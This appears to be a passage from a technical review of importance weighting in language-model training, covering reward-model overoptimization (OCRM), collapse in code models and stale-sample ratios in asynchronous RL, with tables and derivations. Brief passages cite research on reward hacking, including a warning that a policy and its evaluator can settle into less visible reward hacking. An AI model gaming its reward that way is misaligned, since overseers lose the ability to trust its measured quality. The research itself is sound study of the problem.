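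PAWS therefore gives every action in a segment the same fixed weight, $\exp(A(\tau)/\lambda)$, where $A(\tau)$ is the segment's total advantage. Across ten manipulation tasks with 500 preference pairs, this gave a success rate of 78%, compared with 63% to 67% for weights from single actions. With 50 pairs, segment weights gave 51% to 52% and single-action weights gave 40% to 44%. Both methods used fixed weights, so the difference came from how well the advantage model could estimate them. Segment weights suit this data because each segment came from one policy of roughly constant skill. They would be less suitable for a segment that mixed good and bad actions.

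Taranovic and colleagues choose $\lambda$, which plays the role of $\beta$, by setting a target for the effective sample size. With 500 pairs, a target of 10% of the data worked best of the values they tried. With 50 pairs, a considerably larger share worked better, since 10% would leave the policy with very few examples to learn from.

### Code models that collapse

In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) report a failure that might seem to count against fixed weights. They trained code models for ten epochs on 8,321 stored Python programs that people had written for 609 problems, then tested the models on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen 0.5B solved at the first attempt, at each of four learning rates.

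| Learning rate | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 7 | 26 | 33 | 23 |
| 0.00003 | 17 | 48 | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.00005 | 44 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 1 |

The highest rates brought quick gains and then collapse. Larger models followed the same pattern. Qwen 7B, for example, rose from 64% to 79% after one epoch and ended at 0%.

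The loss in these runs is $-\hat{A}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the programs, with no importance ratio or KL penalty. The weight $\hat{A}$ is an advantage, computed by comparing a program's reward with those of three others for the same problem and rescaling the result. A correct program gets a reward of 1, one that fails its tests −0.1, one that crashes −0.5 and one that doesn't compile −1. In a group with one of each, the advantages are about 1.6, 0.07, −0.5 and −1.2. These weights are fixed, but some are negative, whereas an exponential weight is always positive.

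The two-answer example shows why the sign of the weights matters. With weights of 1 and −1, the loss is $-\log p + \log(1-p)$, which is minus the log-odds of the better answer. The loss falls without limit as the log-odds rise, and its gradient with respect to them is constant. With exponential weights, the loss has a minimum where the better answer's probability is 73%. Negative weights also don't define a target distribution, since multiplying a probability by a negative number doesn't give a probability.

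The measurements are consistent with this explanation. In two of the collapsed runs, the variance of the programs' token log-probabilities exceeded 3,000, compared with less than 0.12 at the lowest learning rates. Anand and colleagues also found that the model's preference for its own choice of token over the stored one usually grew faster on incorrect programs than on correct ones, and they consider this a main factor in the collapse. High learning rates and repeated passes over a small dataset may also have contributed.

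Anand and colleagues suggest adding new programs to prevent collapse, but the evidence for this is weak. Replacing the programs with others for the same problems raised Qwen 0.5B's best score from 42% to 46%. An earlier run with the same settings had reached 48% on the original programs, so the gain is smaller than the difference between the two runs on those programs. Training on the first replacement set also ended in collapse, at 1%.

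## Reweighting reward-model data as the policy changes

Fixed reward-based weights require scoring each stored response only once, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model has to score new responses throughout training. The developer fits the reward model to preference pairs from the initial policy, then trains the policy to score higher. As the policy changes, its responses look less like the reward model's training data. The scores keep rising while quality, as people judge it, levels off or falls, a problem called *overoptimization*.

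*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as covariate shift. Its method, OCRM, gives the old preference pairs new importance weights as the policy changes and retrains the reward model on them, without collecting new responses or labels.

### Overoptimization as covariate shift

Reward models usually assume that a person prefers response $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for pairs written by a policy $\pi$ is

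$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(R) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\pi}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose summaries of one, two and three sentences have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, but the reward model can only score a summary by multiplying its number of sentences by a slope. The best slope then depends on which policy wrote the pairs.

| | Initial policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
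| Share of one-, two- and three-sentence summaries | 45%, 45%, 10% | 5%, 35%, 60% |
| Average true reward | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Best slope for this policy's pairs | 0.94 | −0.33 |
| Pairs of unequal length that the slope 0.94 ranks correctly | 85% | 18% |

The initial policy rarely writes three-sentence summaries, so its pairs mostly show that two sentences are better than one, and the fitted slope favours length. If training on this slope moves the policy until every summary has three sentences, the average score rises from 1.6 to 2.8, but the true reward falls back to 1.0.

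More pairs from the initial policy wouldn't help, because the slope is 0.94 even with unlimited data. A reward model with a separate score for each length would be right for both policies. As in Shimodaira's regressions, the mix of examples matters in large samples only because the model is misspecified. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes the problem as a decision made with a misspecified model whose use changes the data distribution.

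### The weight of a preference pair

Let $\pi_0$ be the initial policy and $\pi_t$ the current one. The probability of a labelled pair is the probability of the prompt, times the probabilities of the two responses, times the probability of the label. The importance weight is the ratio of this product under the two policies:

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_t(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

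The prompt probability cancels because the prompts come from the same source. The label probability cancels because a person's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. The developer therefore needs only the two policies' probabilities for the stored responses. (A related method, WPO, uses only the numerator, which Ackermann and colleagues criticize.)

In the summary example, the probability ratios for summaries of one, two and three sentences are 0.11, 0.78 and 6. A pair of two- and three-sentence summaries gets a weight of 4.7, and a pair of one- and two-sentence summaries gets 0.09. With enough old pairs, these weights change the slope from 0.94 to −0.33, and the reward model then ranks 82% of the later policy's unequal pairs correctly.

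Multiplying two ratios makes the weights more uneven. In the example, the effective sample size is 26% of the number stored for single responses and the square of that, about 7%, for pairs. The KL divergence also doubles, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the number of pairs required is roughly the square of the number of single responses required.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for the weighted fit. Let $\tilde R$ be the reward model that minimizes the weighted loss on $n$ pairs, and $R^*$ the best available one for the current policy. If no loss exceeds $C$ and no weight exceeds $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

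$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\tilde R) - \mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(R^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available reward models can fit random noise in $n$ examples. Both terms are proportional to the largest weight, $W$, and typically shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. At that rate, if $W$ is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many pairs.

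The language-model experiments used 278,496 pairs. At 95% confidence, the bound's second term alone reaches $C$, the largest possible loss, when $W$ is about 194. A pair has that weight if each of its two responses has become 14 times as probable, which for a 50-token summary takes an increase of only 5.4% per token. The bound shows that the method works with enough data, but it gives no guarantee for a dataset of this size after realistic drift.

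### Refreshing the weights in stages

The weights are correct for only one policy, so in principle the developer should retrain the reward model after every policy update. That would be far too expensive, and OCRM does it in stages instead:

1. The initial policy writes pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and the developer trains a reward model with equal weights.
2. The developer trains the policy for $k$ updates with this reward model and a KL penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the stage.
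3. The software computes the current policy's probability for every stored response and recalculates the weights.
4. The developer retrains the reward model on the same pairs with the new weights and returns to step 2.

The developer trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network, the value function, to predict rewards. At each new stage, the developer resets the value function and the optimizer's stored averages because both reflect the old reward model.

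In the experiments, long stages of 100,000 training responses gave the best final result. Shorter stages improved the policy faster at first but then fell behind, even though their weights should be more accurate because they have less time to become stale. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the newly reset value function is inaccurate early in each stage, so frequent resets lead to poor policy updates.

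Adding stages raised OCRM's win rate, but by less each time. In a single run on summarization, PPO had a win rate of 59.7%, while OCRM reached 68.6% with two stages, 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. Recomputing the weights took about 10 minutes per stage and retraining the reward model took 42, so three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

### Experiments in two dimensions and with language models

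In the simplest demonstration, which has no language model, the policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward varies over the square in a pattern of peaks and dips. The reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent the whole pattern. With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose at first, then fell as the reward model became inaccurate on the policy's new choices. Retraining the reward model with unmodified importance weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best reward in three stages.

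This setting suits importance weighting unusually well because the old samples cover every place the policy could move to. The initial policy is a broad normal distribution, and its density even in the corners of the square is 4% of its peak.

In the language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human judges. It labelled the pairs and later judged each trained policy's responses against the dataset's reference responses. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering short chatbot requests from AlpacaFarm. The baselines included PPO, DPO, WPO and RLP-SPG, which samples new responses from the current policy and automatically labels those that agree with many others as better. The table shows win rates.

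| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
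| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9B runs replaced PPO with GRPO, a variant without a value function. Three-stage OCRM beat every baseline on both tasks. Its gains over PPO on AlpacaFarm were only about 3 percentage points and came from single runs. The 28-point gain with Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the benefit, since PPO did worse there than with the 1B model and its training may have gone badly. Only the first column's results are averages, over three runs per method, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM.

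Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, for labelling and judging. The win rate on TL;DR rose from 57.0% with PPO to 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues weighted the pairs almost equally. They used relative weights, which their settings cap at 10, and raised them to the power $\eta = 0.001$. The largest possible weight is then $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less probable still has a weight of 0.90.

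The paper describes its exponent of 0.001 as roughly taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, since AlpacaFarm responses have 106 tokens. A geometric mean would require an exponent of about 1/106, or 0.009, so 0.001 makes the weights much flatter.

They also tested larger exponents on TL;DR with two stages, without the relative weights. The middle column below is calculated from the exponent.

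| Exponent $\eta$ | Weight of a pair that is $e^{100}$ times less probable | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 72.2% |

Every setting beat PPO, at 64.4%, but the win rate shows no trend as the weights go from nearly equal to very unequal. We would expect some pattern if the weights were the main cause of the gain. The table has no row for $\eta = 0$, which would retrain the reward model with equal weights. Retraining might help by itself, because a second reward model makes somewhat different mistakes from the first. This control matters because random weights produced most of the improvement in one of the image experiments on wrong labels.

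OCRM's gains may also come from the KL penalty, whose reference moves to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6%, and PPO with the moving reference but the original reward model scored 67.5%. Full OCRM scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with two stages. Resetting the value function alone added 0.4 points.

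In their 2026 paper on gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues studied the moving reference without reweighting. With GRPO and the same gold model, the moving reference raised Pythia 1B's win rate on TL;DR from 62.2% to 78.1%. It also gave large gains with Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 0.5B, but none with Qwen 1.5B. The set-up differs from the OCRM experiments, so the 78.1% isn't directly comparable with OCRM's 73.6%. The result still shows that a policy can improve this much with an unchanged reward model.

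Repeatedly moving the reference has the same ideal target as a weaker KL penalty, but weakening the penalty didn't match its results in either paper. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to how training proceeds. Late in each stage, the gradients became smaller and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell. The policy seems to have settled on responses that the existing reward model judged more accurately.

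### What old pairs can show about new behaviour

The support condition holds formally here, as Ackermann and colleagues note, but a finite dataset can still miss new behaviour. Suppose the later policy starts every summary with a phrase that the initial policy used once in a million summaries. The 278,496 pairs contain 556,992 responses, and the chance that none of them has the phrase is 57%. If none does, the reward model cannot learn from those pairs whether people like the phrase, however the pairs are weighted.

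By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, a dataset of 278,496 pairs, or about $e^{12.5}$, is enough for a KL divergence of at most roughly 6 nats per response. A divergence of 20 nats per response would require about $e^{40}$ pairs, which is more than $10^{17}$. The KL axis of one plot in the OCRM paper extends to 80 nats.

The rule may be too pessimistic here because it allows for the hardest quantity to estimate. A reward model can generalize from old pairs to new responses that share the features people care about. If only the number of sentences matters, as in the example, the relevant weights are those of the three lengths, which vary far less than the weights of whole texts. But the raw weights still depend on every token, including choices that don't affect quality.

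*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that when a dataset is too small for its target, tempering can bring the target closer to the data. Flattening the weights with exponent $\eta$ does this, because the weighted responses then represent a distribution proportional to $\pi_0^{1-\eta}\pi_t^{\eta}$. At $\eta = 0.001$, this distribution is very close to the initial policy, so flattening removes the noise but also nearly all of the correction.

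Errors in the first reward model also affect the weights used to correct it. Responses that it scores too highly get large weights because the policy has learned to favour them. Weights fixed by reward also emphasise these responses, but they do so directly from the scores. The large weights are useful if the dataset contains enough of these responses to show that their scores are too high. If it contains only a few, random errors in their labels dominate the new fit.

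In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar case, in which a two-layer network's training examples are weighted using a frozen, imperfect reward model. They prove that errors in that model can amplify both approximation error and sampling noise in the new network, which narrows the range of KL-penalty strengths that their guarantee covers. They also find that very steep weights early in training concentrate on a few misleading examples before the network has learned which features matter, which is a reason to start with gentler weights.

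### Fresh labels and other ways to refresh a reward model

Collecting new preferences on the current policy's responses avoids the problem of missing behaviour but requires more labelling. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds on AlpacaFarm, with a gold model as judge. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model was then used to train a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance, although some overoptimization remained and most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

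Training the reward model on pairs from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest round's pairs. The larger dataset may be part of the reason, but data from a mixture of policies also covers both old and new behaviour without large weights. Restarting the policy from its initial state each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, even with a better reward model. OCRM continues from the previous policy, so an early mistake could be hard to undo.

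Ackermann and colleagues did not compare OCRM with fresh labels, but results from Google DeepMind suggest how much information fresh responses can add. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated human choices. Their baseline took all its response pairs from the initial policy, as OCRM does. Collecting pairs from newer policies, periodically or after every batch of 64 prompts, gave much higher win rates for the same number of choices. Their best method also picked the pairs its reward model was most uncertain about, and with fewer than 20,000 choices it matched the baseline's result with 200,000. That tenfold saving came from fresh responses, better selection and a change to the policy update that prevented collapse, all together.

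Other recent methods update the reward model during training with few or no new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the policy's new responses together with the reward model's own scores. Unlike reweighted old pairs, these responses show the new behaviour, but no person has judged them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) recalibrates an auxiliary reward model on examples with human feedback at every iteration, then uses it to score the rest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle into a less visible form of reward hacking.

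A corrected reward can also fail again once the policy changes further. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired reward functions for longer than the repair had lasted. The longer training improved the policy in a pandemic simulation but made it worse in a blood-glucose simulation.

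## Importance ratios for stale samples in reinforcement learning

OCRM reweights old preference pairs, but its policy still trains on fresh responses that it generates itself. In large reinforcement learning runs, the policy's own responses are often out of date too, because generating them is slow. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation takes from about 70% to more than 90% of each training step. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter responses, generation took 49% to 58%.

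In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the slowest response in the batch, and the sampler then waits for the trainer. *Asynchronous* training removes both waits. One group of processors keeps sampling responses from a copy of the policy that is refreshed from time to time, while another group computes gradients and updates the policy. The *lag* of a response is the number of updates between the copy that generated it and the policy now being trained on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that lag also builds up while finished responses wait to be used for training. Some systems load new parameters partway through a response, so its beginning and end come from different policies.

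### The stored denominator and the recomputed numerator

The importance weight of a stale response is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, usually called the *importance ratio* in this literature. The sampler records the denominator, token by token, as it generates the response. The trainer recomputes the numerator at every update by running the current model over the stored text.

With the recomputed ratio, the average update equals the gradient of the current policy's expected reward. Suppose the policy that generated the samples answered a question correctly half the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the baseline is 0.5. The table shows the average update to the log-odds of the correct answer as the policy improves.

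| Current probability of the correct answer | Ratio recomputed | Ratio frozen at 60% | No ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The push in the second column is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks toward zero as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. Without the ratio, the push never shrinks, because half the stored answers are wrong and training keeps lowering their probability as if the policy still gave them half the time. In effect, training maximizes an advantage-weighted log-likelihood of the old responses, which has no maximum here, as with the code models that collapsed. Freezing the ratio when the policy reaches 60% has much the same result, because training then maximizes the same kind of log-likelihood for the policy as it was at that moment.

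### One ratio per response or one per token

Many systems multiply each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone, because the product of the token ratios can become enormous over a long response. These single-token ratios stay much closer to 1, but they correct only the choice of that token. The text before and after it still follows the old policy.

This bias can reverse an update. Suppose the first token of a solution commits the model to method A or method B. The old policy succeeded 50% of the time with A and 60% with B. The current policy succeeds 90% of the time with A and still 60% with B, so it should choose A more often. With token ratios, the update to the first token is still based on the old success rates and pushes towards B. The sequence ratio corrects this by weighting successful A solutions by an extra factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and failed ones by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which raises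 A's weighted average success rate to 90%.

*COPC* (2026) also points out that correcting the ratio leaves the advantages dependent on continuations from the stale policy, and it corrects the two separately. Methods with a value function have a related problem, since the value network also learns from old responses. In *BRACE*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply ratios over only a limited stretch of tokens and carry the later reward back with a constant weight, because a product over a long response would drift exponentially. Their training stayed stable with a lag of 50 updates.

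### Ways of limiting large ratios

PPO limits the ratio $r$ of each token by maximizing

$$\min\big(r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has a ratio above 1.2, or one with a negative advantage has a ratio below 0.8, the expression is constant and the token contributes no gradient. The rule stops the policy from moving further on the same evidence. It doesn't limit a token with a negative advantage and a very large ratio, so some software adds a second cap for that case.

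Clipping also turns noise in the advantage estimate into bias. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) considers a token with a ratio already above the clipping limit and a true advantage of zero, whose estimated advantage is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability. The positive and negative updates should cancel on average, but PPO removes only the positive ones, which leaves an average advantage of $-\sigma/2$.

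*Truncation* caps the ratio itself. This gives too little weight to responses that have become much more probable, which may be the ones that reflect what the policy has recently learned. CISPO truncates token ratios but keeps every token's gradient. *Masking* gives responses or tokens with extreme ratios a weight of zero. M2PO, for example, masks the most extreme tokens until a measure of the ratios' spread falls below a threshold.

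Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the product of the $T$ token ratios with their geometric mean, $w^{1/T}$, and then clips it. If every token ratio is 1.01, the geometric mean is also 1.01, however long the response is. The table applies three of these methods to four responses of 100 tokens each.

| Method | Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence ratios | 20, 2, 1, 0.1 | 1.3 |
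| Truncated at 8 | 8, 2, 1, 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Masked above 8 | 0, 2, 1, 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Geometric mean, before clipping | 1.03, 1.01, 1, 0.98 | 4.0 |

The geometric mean of the token ratios has a nearly perfect effective sample size because it removes nearly all of the correction. For a 100-token response, it raises the sequence ratio to the power 0.01, so the weighted data stay close to the old policy's distribution.

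Exact ratios give the right estimate on average, so their error is noise, which a larger batch or fresher responses will reduce. Truncation, masking and the geometric mean change that average, and a larger batch can't correct this. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes a cap whose bias shrinks as groups of responses get larger. It scales down a whole group only when the group's average ratio is too high. The true average ratio is 1, so the cap rarely applies to large groups. Capping each response separately leaves a bias in groups of any size.

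### A collapse at ten steps of lag

Noise in a correct weight can still ruin a training run. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. They truncated sequence ratios at 8, which had delayed collapse longest among the caps and masks they tried. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one then shot up, and training reward and held-out accuracy fell sharply. A smaller model failed in the same way on grade-school mathematics. On arithmetic puzzles, its accuracy fell almost to zero within about 50 steps.

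When a few responses carry most of the weight, they determine the update, so their random errors move the policy and make the next ratios more uneven. The order of events doesn't prove that a low effective sample size started this cycle, because policy drift also lowers the effective sample size. A stronger test is to adjust training based on the effective sample size and see whether the collapse still happens.

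Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), does this through the learning rate:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the effective sample size as a share of the batch and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the same share in training without lag. If the share falls to a quarter of its normal value, the learning rate halves. The square root comes from a common rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. VCPO still truncates the weights in the update, but it computes the effective sample size from the untruncated ratios, since truncation would hide part of the problem.

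VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from each reward. The baseline with the lowest variance is

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2\,R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$. Take two responses with equally long gradients, weights 3 and 1, and rewards 1 and 0. The usual baseline, 0.5, multiplies their gradients by 1.5 and −0.5. The new one, 0.9, multiplies them by 0.3 and −0.9, and the sum of the squares drops from 2.5 to 0.9. With exact ratios, a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With truncated ratios that is no longer quite true, so VCPO accepts some bias here.

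Each of the two changes improved stability and accuracy by itself, and the combination did best. The table compares VCPO with synchronous training.

| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
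| AIME 2025, with software tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The paper's main reported speedup, 2.5 times, comes from the last row, where the lag was only two updates. Part of that speedup came from the VCPO run taking 220 steps instead of 300, and the speedup per step was about 1.8 times. In a separate test, training with Qwen2.5-7B stayed stable at a lag of 128 and matched synchronous accuracy. This was a stress test, since a lag of 128 saves no more time than a lag of ten.

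Simpler remedies did worse. With a learning rate ten times smaller, training was more stable, but the policy learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. A small KL penalty didn't prevent collapse, and sequence-level masking discarded nearly every response.

### Lag and learning rate together

The effect of lag depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes of the sampler. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using token ratios and PPO clipping with no further correction for lag. In the main experiment, no run with $S\eta$ at or below $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ collapsed, and every run at or above $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ did. Doubling the refresh interval therefore roughly halves the largest learning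 rate that avoids collapse.

Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate but not on $S$. Runs collapsed after 32 updates at a rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$. These timings are coarse because a collapse could be dated only to a refresh of the sampler. A lower rate can simply delay the collapse, so a run that looks healthy after 200 updates may still collapse later. With $S = 32$, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at a rate of $10^{-7}$ but not at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ during the full run of about 1,400 updates.

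### A power of the ratio chosen by effective sample size

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) shrinks large weights, whereas VCPO keeps them and takes smaller steps. TETPO raises each sequence ratio to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, as in the flattened weights for regression, and chooses a new $\alpha$ for every group of eight responses to a prompt. The software picks the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the effective sample size to at least 85% of the group size. For the four ratios 20, 2, 1 and 0.1, this $\alpha$ is about 0.22, which gives weights of roughly 2.0, 1.2, 1 and 0.6.

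As with OCRM's flattened weights, the target for a fixed $\alpha$ lies between the old policy and the current one. As the policy drifts and the ratios spread out, $\alpha$ falls and the target moves towards the old policy. If the log ratios within a group typically differ from their mean by 10 nats, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.04, which removes most of the correction. TETPO therefore limits noise by changing the target, and it changes the target most when the responses are most out of date.

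Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested TETPO with each response's lag drawn at random from 1 to 32 updates. Over five mathematics benchmarks and three runs, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 44.4% with TETPO, 42.3% with M2PO, 39.0% with GSPO and 34.2% with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B reached 18.5% with TETPO and at most 16.2% with any other method. The comparison did not include VCPO.

TETPO never gives a response a weight of exactly zero, but the PPO clipping it applies after tempering can still remove a response's contribution. In the four-response example, the largest weight is 1.66 after dividing by the group's average. This is above PPO's limit of 1.2, so that response contributes nothing if its advantage is positive. The ratios in the experiments were approximate because the sampler drew only from the more likely tokens at each position, while the software recorded the probabilities from before this cut. The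 bound on the effective sample size still holds for such ratios, but the proof about the target distribution doesn't cover them. The theory also doesn't account for choosing $\alpha$ from the same responses that it reweights.

### Token ratios with a cost for later drift

Bai and colleagues keep the token ratio and change what it multiplies. Training proceeds in rounds, each with a frozen reference $\pi_k$, the policy at the start of the round. The goal of a round is high reward with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$, so its best policy has the familiar form $\pi_k e^{R/\beta}/Z$. Leaving out the baseline, the update for token $t$ is

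$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}\left(R - \beta\sum_{j \ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_k(y_j)}\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t),$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum charges the token for drift from the reference at its own position and at all later ones.

They prove that the average update is zero at the round's best policy and nowhere else, even if a mixture of old policies wrote the responses. At the best policy, the drift cost of the complete response equals $R - \beta\log Z$, so the reward minus the cost from token $t$ onwards equals $\beta\log Z$ plus the cost of the tokens before $t$. Neither term depends on which token the model chooses at $t$, so every possible choice has the same coefficient, and the token ratio makes their contributions to the average update cancel.

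The token ratio's bias thus disappears at the target, although updates on the way there can still point in the wrong direction, as in the example with methods A and B. The proof also requires old responses that cover every relevant context and a policy that can adjust its token probabilities independently in each one. The practical method, Proximal KL, also departs from the theory by capping each token's log ratio in the drift cost, sometimes counting only the next few dozen tokens, and rescaling rewards within each group. Any of these changes can shift where training settles.

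In seven comparisons with stale or reused responses, Proximal KL had a higher average accuracy than GRPO on eight mathematics benchmarks, by up to 2.58 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B at a staleness setting of 16, Proximal KL averaged 48.4% and GRPO averaged 46.1%. With fresh responses used only once, the two methods did about equally well. When the sampler received new parameters only every 64 updates, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates with Proximal KL and about 640 with GRPO. At that model size, accuracy dropped sharply with both CISPO and a plain policy gradient with token ratios.

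One of their experiments tested the recomputed token ratio by replacing it with either the geometric mean or a constant 1, while keeping the KL penalty. Held-out accuracy fell substantially with both replacements, but not with the token ratio. The experiment covered only one configuration, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it is good evidence that the ratio matters and that the KL penalty can't replace it.

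### Differences between sampling and training software

Responses can be off-policy even with no lag. Sampling software is built for speed and often rounds numbers more coarsely than the trainer does, so the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token with the same parameters. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this mismatch from lag:

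$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{q(y_t)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{q(y_t)}.$$

Here $q$ is the probability the sampler used, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the trainer computes with the sampler's parameters. The first term on the right is lag, and the second is software mismatch. The mismatch stayed near 0.02 nats per token over 40 updates when the sampler stored its parameters as 8-bit numbers. When the sampler never received new parameters, the lag grew about a hundredfold because each distorted update increased the lag for the next one.

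Different corrections work for the two problems. *Score centring* subtracts the average gradient under the sampler from each token's gradient, so an advantage shared by every possible next token has no net effect on the policy. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles after 40 updates. Training with neither problem reached 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler never updated |
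|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Token ratios truncated at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
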